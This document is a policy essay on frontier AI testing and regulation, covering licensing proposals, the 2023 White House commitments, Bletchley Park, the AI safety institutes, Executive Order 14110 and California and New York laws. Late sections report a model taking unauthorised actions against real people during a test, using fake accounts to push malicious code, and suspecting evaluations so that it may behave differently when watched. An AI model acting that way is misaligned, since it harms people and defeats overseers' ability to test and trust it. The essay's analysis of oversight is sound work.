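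The tests themselves posed a more practical difficulty. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that most dangerous-capability evaluations consisted of red teaming with improvised methods. Shevlane and colleagues feared that people would trust the tests too much and release dangerous models that had passed them. Companies might also train their models to do well on the tests without making them safer, much as Volkswagen had built cars that passed emissions tests but polluted more on the road. Keeping some tests secret would make this harder.

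Defenders of licensing replied that governments should first pay for better tests and standards, and introduce licences once there was evidence of severe danger. This spares companies from having to pass meaningless tests, but it assumes the evidence will arrive in time. *Frontier AI Regulation* itself argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. If so, the first clear evidence might come from a model already released. A limited release with monitoring, as in the paper's second group, is a better answer because an agency could use it while the tests were still poor.

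Montgomery objected that harm depends on use. The same model may write jokes and screen job applicants, and only the second use calls for strict rules. Hirono pointed out at the hearing that it is hard to regulate by intended use, because someone can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with election fraud. Shevlane and colleagues similarly argued that a model with dangerous enough abilities is a risk even in a product that looks harmless.

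Both sides were right about different harms. A licence for GPT-4 could not settle whether a particular bank was using it to discriminate against borrowers, and a lending rule would not stop a customer from asking the model about nerve agents. Smith's layers and the senators' framework allowed both kinds of rule, but neither solved the problem of staffing. Montgomery, who preferred to rely on existing agencies, agreed with Senator Christopher Coons that they lacked money and many of the powers they would need.

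The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported the criticism that super-powerful AI was a "science fiction trope" that could draw attention away from existing harms such as discrimination. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that their proposals covered only part of the problem and that governments should deal with present harms urgently. That is a fair reply in principle, but Congress has limited time, and the hearing had to cover elections, copyright, privacy and jobs in a single morning.

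Developers might also move to countries with looser rules. The paper suggested applying the rules to any model available in the country, wherever the developer was based. This could work for a service like ChatGPT, since companies want access to large markets. It would work much less well for published weights, which anyone could download from abroad.

### From the framework to the proposals of 2026

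CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed the five parts of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework with licensing first. The others dealt with legal liability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) supported the licensing plan four days after the framework was announced. Inside Privacy, a law blog, reported that Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

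Congress enacted no licensing law in 2023, and President Biden's October executive order created only a duty to report test results. The AGORA database of AI laws and proposals still listed the framework as not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), in a summary based on a copy from September 2024.

By then the companies' enthusiasm was fading. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing on competition with other countries. Fortune (2025) contrasted his 2023 testimony with his new call for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Smith also testified, and Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *Transcript* that he, Altman and two other company leaders urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Altman had justified licences in 2023 by the power of future models, and the models of 2025 were much more capable than GPT-4, so the evidence about risk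 does not easily explain his change of position. The change also weakens the theory that OpenAI had wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors, since it had more competitors in 2025 than in 2023.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a different design in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for the most advanced models, again with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers that did not take part could not deploy their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill set no score that a model had to reach, which avoided the problem of the missing pass mark but left officials without a clear power to stop a model that did badly.

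In 2026 the dispute moved to how much power the government should have over a model that had already failed. The Next Web reported in October on a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need licences. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a part that would have overridden some state laws.

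In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures resemble the plans of May 2023, which included Shevlane and colleagues' checks before training and a regulator able to act on them.

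Amodei's plan was still a proposal in early December 2026, and the United States had no federal licence for frontier models. Government testing under the executive order of June 2026 was voluntary. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

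## Voluntary promises of outside testing: the White House and Bletchley Park, 2023

In the summer of 2023, while senators were discussing licences, the White House sought voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments, the first of which was to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team new models. In November, governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that governments should help test models before release.

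### What the seven companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments. Each company would carry out "internal and external red-teaming" for every major public release within the document's scope, and would draw on independent experts in particular fields. The introduction refers to a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, partly through external testing. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, most of the seven companies already ran their own red teams, but this was the first time all of them had agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

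The document does not define "independent expert." OpenAI's testers for DALL·E 2 and GPT-4 would have qualified, although OpenAI chose them and set their terms. The companies did not promise testers a minimum amount of time, a version of the model without safeguards, or permission to fine-tune it. ARC's team was not allowed to fine-tune GPT-4 when testing it, and a company could have imposed the same limits on later testers without breaking its commitment.

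The promise to publish results was also weaker in the details than in the introduction. Companies would report on significant new models, including the safety tests they had run, but each could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it judged irresponsible to disclose.

The commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL·E 2. They therefore covered nothing on sale in July 2023. A company behind its rivals could have released a new model as capable as GPT-4 without red-teaming it and still kept its commitments. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the White House changed the scope in September, when eight more companies signed. The new wording covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own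 best one, which brought in companies that were catching up. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

No company faced a penalty, a deadline or an inspection. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House presented the commitments as an interim measure rather than a substitute for law. Bruce Reed, its deputy chief of staff, called them "a bridge to where we need to go", and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect.

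### The five listed harms and the GPT-4 system card

The first commitment lists five subjects that deserve significant attention in red teaming. All five have counterparts in the GPT-4 system card, where OpenAI had sorted the model's risks under twelve headings four months earlier.

| White House list, July 2023 | Closest heading in the GPT-4 system card | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Proliferation of Conventional and Unconventional Weapons | The card also covers nuclear weapons |
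| Cyber capabilities | Cybersecurity | The list adds that such abilities can help defenders |
| System interaction and tool use | Interactions with Other Systems | The list adds control of physical systems |
| Models' capacity to copy themselves or "self-replicate" | Potential for Risky Emergent Behaviors | The card's heading is much broader |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Harms of Representation, Allocation, and Quality of Service | Little, though the card's heading is more specific |

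The other seven headings in the card have no separate entry in the list: hallucinations, harmful content, disinformation, privacy, economic impacts, acceleration (a race between developers) and overreliance. Privacy appears in a later commitment on research, and the promise to label AI-generated images and sound partly addresses disinformation. Wang and colleagues include nuclear threats in their summary of the first commitment, but the White House text does not mention them.

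The matches on weapons, hacking and bias are weak evidence that the list came from the tests of GPT-4, because officials had worried about all three for years. Self-replication is better evidence, because that concern would not have come from drug approval or aviation. ARC's team had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for it, and both companies were among the seven signatories. In May 2023 Altman had described such a test to the Senate, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had listed something very similar the same month. The White House cited no source for its list, so the item could have come from the system card, Altman, the paper or the companies' own staff. But all of these trace back to the same small group of people who were developing the tests.

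The White House's July wording was narrower than ARC's test, which had also covered earning money and avoiding shutdown. A company could arguably satisfy that wording by checking whether a model can install a copy of itself on a second machine, which is only one step towards surviving without human help.

### The agreement at Bletchley Park

Britain had started asking for access before the White House announcement. *Time* reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of three AI companies and got each to agree to give a new government task force access to its latest models before release. In June 2023 Sunak said at London Tech Week that the laboratories had committed to "early or priority access", the *New Statesman* reported. That phrase is looser than access before release, since a government could have priority over other customers and still receive a model on launch day.

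The summit's session on testing took place on 2 November. Ten countries and the European Union took part, with ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately). The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome:

- Developers remained responsible for devising and running safety tests.
- Governments recognised a growing role in seeing that external evaluations took place, both before and after deployment.
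- The tests should look for potentially harmful capabilities, especially those that threaten national security, public safety or society.
- Governments planned to invest in their own ability to test, and to share results, where it was safe, with other countries in which a model would be available.

In July, a company could have met its commitment by hiring any outside expert. At Bletchley, governments took on a role in the testing, which a UK government press release (2023) described as a move away from leaving the judgment of safety "solely with the companies". Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI), whose first task was to prepare an evaluation process for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

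Sunak called the result a landmark agreement to test new models before release, and announced that companies would deepen the access they already gave the task force. In the published statement, however, the participants only "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and no company promised to hand over a model. The statement described a role for governments in the external evaluation of models developed "within their countries". Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the other leading developers were American, so the statement gave Britain no clear claim to test a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

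The participants also did not agree on practical terms, including how long before a launch the institute would receive a model, whether it would get the weights or only API access, and whether it could test the model without its safeguards. They did not settle who could publish the results or what would happen if the institute found something dangerous.

### Scoring the White House commitments

A year after the July announcement, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found evidence of red teaming and watermarking, but less progress on sharing information and reporting publicly.

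Wang and colleagues studied all 16 signatories more systematically. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for evidence the companies had made public by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6 percent), and the whole team discussed the rest.

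The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so the researchers suspected that the July group's business practices had already suited the commitments better.

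Some of the most relevant scores were much lower. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red teaming that covered every risk in the first commitment. They were also the only companies credited with sharing information with the government, because they had signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

Protecting model weights scored lowest of the eight commitments, with 11 companies at zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The 17 percent figure fits the other results, because three companies met two of the three indicators and the remaining two can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17 percent.

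These scores measure what companies published, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except for the commitment on public reporting, and there are good reasons to keep some security details secret. In other respects the scores are generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they didn't make any. A yes-or-no indicator for external red teaming also can't show whether the testers had two days or two months.

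The study also could not show how much the commitments had changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody had recorded each company's practices at the start. White House officials had acknowledged in July 2023 that some companies were already doing some of what they promised. Wang and colleagues considered the lack of any way to monitor the promises a basic design flaw, and recommended that signatories of future commitments publish a report after six months on what they had done.

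### Access for the government institutes in 2024

In February 2024, within months of the summit, the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were asking the British government how long tests would take and what would happen if AISI found risks, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. AISI had begun testing released models and had access to some unreleased ones, such as Google's Gemini Ultra. No rule stopped a company from releasing a model after a bad result. The companies' questions suggest that no private agreement at Bletchley had settled these points.

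Later that spring AISI wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. In April it had also tested publicly available models on hacking, chemistry and biology, and autonomy, and found that even basic tricks defeated their safeguards.

A committee of British MPs was less satisfied. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee found AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before deployment. The committee regarded refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement and asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. The complaint was fair if the companies had promised what Sunak announced, but going by the published statement alone, a company could have answered that it had never agreed to give Britain its models. The committee's finding and AISI's more positive account could both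 be true, since some companies could have cooperated while others refused.

*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024, including one from OpenAI. That total is not a count of pre-deployment tests. The institute still had no legal powers, and officials hoped that promised legislation would make it easier to work with more companies.

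That month the British and American institutes published their first joint pre-deployment test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December. Both covered biology, hacking and software development. Governments had planned this kind of cooperation at Bletchley about a year earlier. The institutes could tell developers about problems before launch but had no power to delay a release, and they published each report only after the model was on sale.

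### The two institutes in 2026

Britain's institute, still abbreviated AISI, is now the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and in 2026 it announced agreements to collaborate with Germany and the Australian AI Safety Institute.

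Access has also created risks. After Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people during one of the institute's tests in July 2026, the institute paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access and beginning to monitor tests as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

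The US institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politicians soften the findings, while others thought it might bring CAISSI more influence and money.

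The Trump administration has also continued to rely on voluntary arrangements. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that it finalised a framework in August 2026 for testing models' hacking abilities. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether it answered the questions that participants had left unsettled at Bletchley.

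On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that each company would set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments, which promised external red teaming of models and systems. The new accord adds an outside check on each company's internal controls. But in November the administration still had not said how it would monitor what the companies did, so the accord had the same main weakness that Wang and colleagues had found in the 2023 commitments.

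### Models that suspect a test

Models now often consider whether someone is testing them, which is a problem even for testers with good access and one that hardly anyone discussed in 2023. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

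A model can consider the possibility that a situation is a test without concluding that it is one, and even a model that reaches that conclusion can behave as it would anywhere else. But testers usually can't tell. Suppose they run Heron, the invented model, through 1,000 situations in which it could deceive its user, and it never does. If every run were equally informative, they could be fairly confident that Heron deceives people less than 0.3 percent of the time in such situations. But if Heron mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in 960 of the runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves without that thought. Forty runs without deception are compatible with a rate of up to about 7 percent. Heron may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down.

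A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down, and Anthropic has tried to measure such suspicions by examining the model's internal calculations. In 43 percent of transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Such an estimate would be more useful than the frequency of awareness, because test results would be a more reliable guide to a model that always suspected a test but acted the same regardless than to one that noticed a tenth of its tests and behaved well only in those.

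The uncertainty has already led to a disagreement over test results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than the other models they compared it with, but they disagreed about why newer models did better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been more aware of being in a test. Customers will benefit from the improvement if it came from training, but may not if it came from test awareness.

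Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can do real damage. When AISI's researchers reconstructed the July 2026 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advised testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

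Tests for dangerous capabilities, the main kind governments had in mind at Bletchley, suffer less from this problem than tests of a model's tendencies. A model that produces a working attack has shown it can do so, whether or not it believes it is being tested. But a model that suspects a test might still hold back.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists test awareness among the reasons examining a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. They could then study a model during development and see how the company uses it, instead of relying only on staged situations. Apollo has begun working towards such a role itself, so it would benefit if companies or governments adopted the idea.

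## Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report test results

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, three days before governments and companies discussed testing at Bletchley Park. The companies' promises in July had been voluntary, but section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report test results and other information to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules of their own.

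### What developers had to report

The duty applied to companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching these abilities.

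The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis":

- Companies had to describe their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training from sophisticated attackers.
- They had to state who owned and possessed the models' weights, and how they guarded them.
- They had to report how their models had performed in red-team tests, and what they had done to make the models safer.

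Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where these were and how much computing power they had.

Until Commerce chose other conditions, the order's reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The duty also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Real training runs are slower than the theoretical maximum, and at a third of that speed it would take about five weeks.

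### The red-team clause

The White House defined red teaming as a structured search for flaws in an AI system, often conducted under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. A team made up entirely of the developer's employees would fit that definition.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for red-team tests. Companies would then report results from tests based on those guidelines. In the meantime they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

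- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could find flaws in software and develop ways to exploit them;
- whether it could use software or other tools to affect events, physical or virtual;
- "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

The word "any" limited the duty to tests a company had actually run, so a company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report on that subject. The sentence about tests based on NIST's guidelines also only required companies to report results, though it seems to assume that every covered model would go through those tests. That wording gives some support to the law firm Covington's statement in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the order "requires red-teaming".

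The clause also set no passing score. Suppose Heron, the invented model, had been large enough to be covered and had completed 90 of 200 practice cyberattacks. Before releasing it, the developer would only have had to report that result and describe its safeguards. If the developer had tested only the finished product, by chatting with it for a week, it could have reported a score of zero. The report would have been accurate, but officials would have learned almost nothing from it about what Heron could do.

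The order did not define "self-replication" or "propagation". As with the July commitments, a company could have satisfied the wording with a much narrower test than ARC's.

### Whether GPT-4 would have been covered

OpenAI has not published the amount of computation it used to train GPT-4. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, gave the Senate a rough comparison six weeks before the order. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, described 10²⁶ operations as "several times larger than any AI system made before". The research group Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which fits that description:

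10²⁶ ÷ (2.1 × 10²⁵) ≈ 4.8

GPT-4 would therefore have been covered only if the true figure were nearly five times the estimate. Chips often multiply and add in a single step, but counting that step as one operation or two changes the total by at most a factor of two, which is too little to close the gap.

Because the order set the threshold above existing models, OpenAI would not have had to report ARC's findings on GPT-4, or those of the weapons experts. It would have had to report plans to train a successor above the threshold, because the duty covered intended training. The threshold spared companies from filing reports on products already on sale. It also meant that officials had no right under the order to the detailed results behind the GPT-4 system card, the fullest public account of such tests at the time.

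### Where the clause came from

The order's reporting mechanism closely resembles proposals from RAND, whose president, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House until June 2022. On 19 April 2023, Matheny advised a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. He made a similar proposal to a House committee in June.

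| Date in 2023 | Proposal | What companies would report | Training threshold | Role of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Matheny, to the Senate | Clusters, training runs and trained models | 10²⁷ bit operations | Research into ways of evaluating systems before deployment |
| 22 June | Matheny, to the House | Clusters, training runs and trained models | 10²⁶ operations | Risk assessments before training and red-team tests before deployment |
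| 19 September | Alstott, to the Senate | Clusters | 10²⁶ operations | Independent assessment at each stage, with the option of holding back an unsafe model |
| 30 October | Executive order | Clusters, training, weights and test results | 10²⁶ operations | Results of any red-team tests on four subjects |

The April and June thresholds are closer than they look. One operation on 16-bit numbers counts as sixteen bit operations, so 10²⁷ bit operations would be about 6 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers.

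Matheny testified in April, five weeks after OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card, but did not mention the tests of GPT-4. He proposed the reports as a way to keep advanced AI away from "bad actors", alongside export controls on chips and identity checks on cloud customers. That part of the order could have come from national security policy even if no outsider had tested a language model.

The order's list of subjects for testing probably came from the companies' July commitments. It includes the first four of the five subjects in the July list, in the same sequence, though it narrows the first to biological weapons. It leaves out the fifth, societal risks such as bias, perhaps because a test for discrimination would have been hard to justify under a defence law. The self-replication item in both lists probably originated with the people who were developing tests such as ARC's.

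RAND's influence on the order may have gone beyond testimony. Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, a summary of a Politico investigation, reported that Matheny, Alstott and other RAND staff had helped to draft the reporting requirements. Politico's evidence was an AI researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quoted a RAND spokesman, who said the organisation conducts research and shares it.

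DailyAI also reported that RAND had received significant funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, advised ARC's evaluation team in 2022. These ties connect RAND and ARC through Open Philanthropy, but they don't show that ARC's work reached the people drafting the order.

In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) later reported that Matheny, while working in the White House, had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. Matheny had founded CSET, a Georgetown research centre funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. Buchanan, who helped write the administration's AI policies, told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics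 rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

None of this evidence shows who chose the four test subjects or whether anyone from ARC or OpenAI advised on them. The case for a link between the GPT-4 tests and the clause therefore depends on the similar wording and the order of events.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department gave the job of collecting the reports to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already surveyed industries important to defence. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models covered by the order. The answers are confidential, so the public cannot compare them with the companies' system cards.

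BIS published a proposed rule for regular reports in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The process would have worked like this:

1. Every three months, a company would notify BIS by email if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. The same applied to acquiring a large cluster.
2. BIS would send the company questions about its training, its weights, its red-team results and other safety matters.
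3. The company would have 30 days to reply, 14 days to complete an incomplete reply, and 7 days to answer any further questions.
4. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

The law firm Hinckley Allen warned in a summary, *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply.

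The proposed rule did not tie the reports to a model's release. Suppose Heron's developer notified BIS on 15 April, received questions the same day and launched Heron on 1 May. The developer could have submitted the test results on 15 May, two weeks after the launch. Officials would have known from earlier notifications that a large model was coming, but they might not have known how it had performed in tests when it launched.

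BIS kept the order's four subjects for testing in its explanation of the rule but left them out of the proposed regulation, which referred only to "relevant AI red-team testing". BIS's power to ask about other safety matters was broad enough to cover who had tested a model and for how long, but the rule did not require BIS to ask.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of full-time work for one person. BIS wrote that the threshold for models "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". Nearly a year after the order, the duty to report test results therefore applied to few finished models, if any.

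### Objections to the duty, and the replies

A report is useful only if someone in government can assess it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) supported reporting but warned that agencies might lack the capacity to protect, analyse or act on what they received. It also noted that the order did not specify exactly what the reports should contain. For example, an official who learned only that Heron had completed 90 attacks would not know whether the testers had spent a week or a month on the work.

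Kolt and colleagues proposed much more detailed reports. For biological risks, a developer would describe the size and skills of the testing team, the tools and fine-tuning it had used, and how much the model improved on methods that don't use AI. OpenAI had left several of these details out of the GPT-4 system card. Developers would send commercially sensitive information only to the government. They would share information about risks and safeguards with outside experts and with other developers that contributed reports.

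Officials could make some use of a report even if they could not stop a release. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* gives the example of a developer reporting that its model can find flaws in old software. The government's cybersecurity agency confirms the finding, then arranges for operators of critical infrastructure to use the model to find and fix the flaws. This response has to be fast, so quarterly reports would not suit it well.

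A more damaging objection was that the duty might discourage testing. Kolt and colleagues observed that a company that must disclose its results has a reason to avoid rigorous tests, especially if a bad result could be used against it in court. They suggested protecting companies from liability for what they reported, punishing false reports, and having approved auditors look for them. Even with protection from liability, a company might still prefer not to discover something that would worry officials. Requiring the tests themselves would address this more directly.

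The order's legal basis was also open to question. The Defense Production Act allows the government to collect information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base". BIS argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know whether these were available, reliable and secure. It added that foreign adversaries might use such models, and that test results would show whether the country needed to invest in defences. The argument is convincing for a model's reliability and protection from theft, but strained for a test of whether a consumer chatbot can copy itself, although the act's wording on what information the president may demand is very broad.

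The choice of law may partly explain why the duty was so limited. Alstott had wanted independent assessors and a way to hold back unsafe models, as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. A power to collect information for industry studies is a poor basis for blocking a product, and a power of the kind Alstott wanted would probably have needed a new law.

Opponents in Congress thought the order already went too far. Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, called it "an audacious plan for the government to control AI development". That overstates what section 4.2 did, since a developer that filed its reports could train and release any model it liked. The complaint about burden is also weak, because BIS estimated that reporting would take one employee eight weeks, and a company able to pay for 10²⁶ operations can afford those wages. BIS's figures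 left out the cost of running the tests, but the order did not require anyone to run them.

### Revocation in January 2025

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, before Commerce had finalized its rule. CIO Dive reported that he considered the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. Three days later, he issued a second order directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

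Trump's order of June 2026 partly reversed this course, and the Congressional Research Service found that some of its tasks resembled those in Biden's order. CIO Dive reported that an earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, but technology executives and some of Trump's advisers objected that this was too long. The final text allows up to 30 days. It lets officials examine a model themselves, but only if the developer agrees, whereas Biden's order required reports and gave officials no access to the models.

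### Three successors

The rules that have followed differ most in how they treat outside testers.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Is outside testing required? | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | How it uses outside testers, and how far they were involved with each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed and amended; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | Much the same as in California |
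| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025; developers choose whether to sign | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Its assessment of the model's risks, in a report to the EU's AI Office |

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, and counts fine-tuning towards the total. The law puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

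A developer could meet that requirement by truthfully writing that no outsider had been involved. But the public would know, whereas the reports under Biden's order were confidential. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Barnes and METR had criticised pre-deployment testing for missing several dangers, including internal use.

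California also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to have outsiders test every model, or to stop training at some threshold, breaking the promise can be a violation. This gives some legal force to the conditional promises that ARC's team designed in 2022. A company can still write a weak framework, and it can change its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

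The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments in an earlier version of the bill that would have required yearly third-party audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

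Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without such checks the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group quotes a report commissioned by California's governor, which described how tobacco companies distorted public understanding of the evidence and concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient". The objection is sound where only the company has the evidence, because a false claim about a secret test's results could go undetected for years unless an employee reported it.

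New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act required an annual independent audit and banned the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended version, signed in March 2026, dropped both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its rules on frameworks and model reports closely follow California's.

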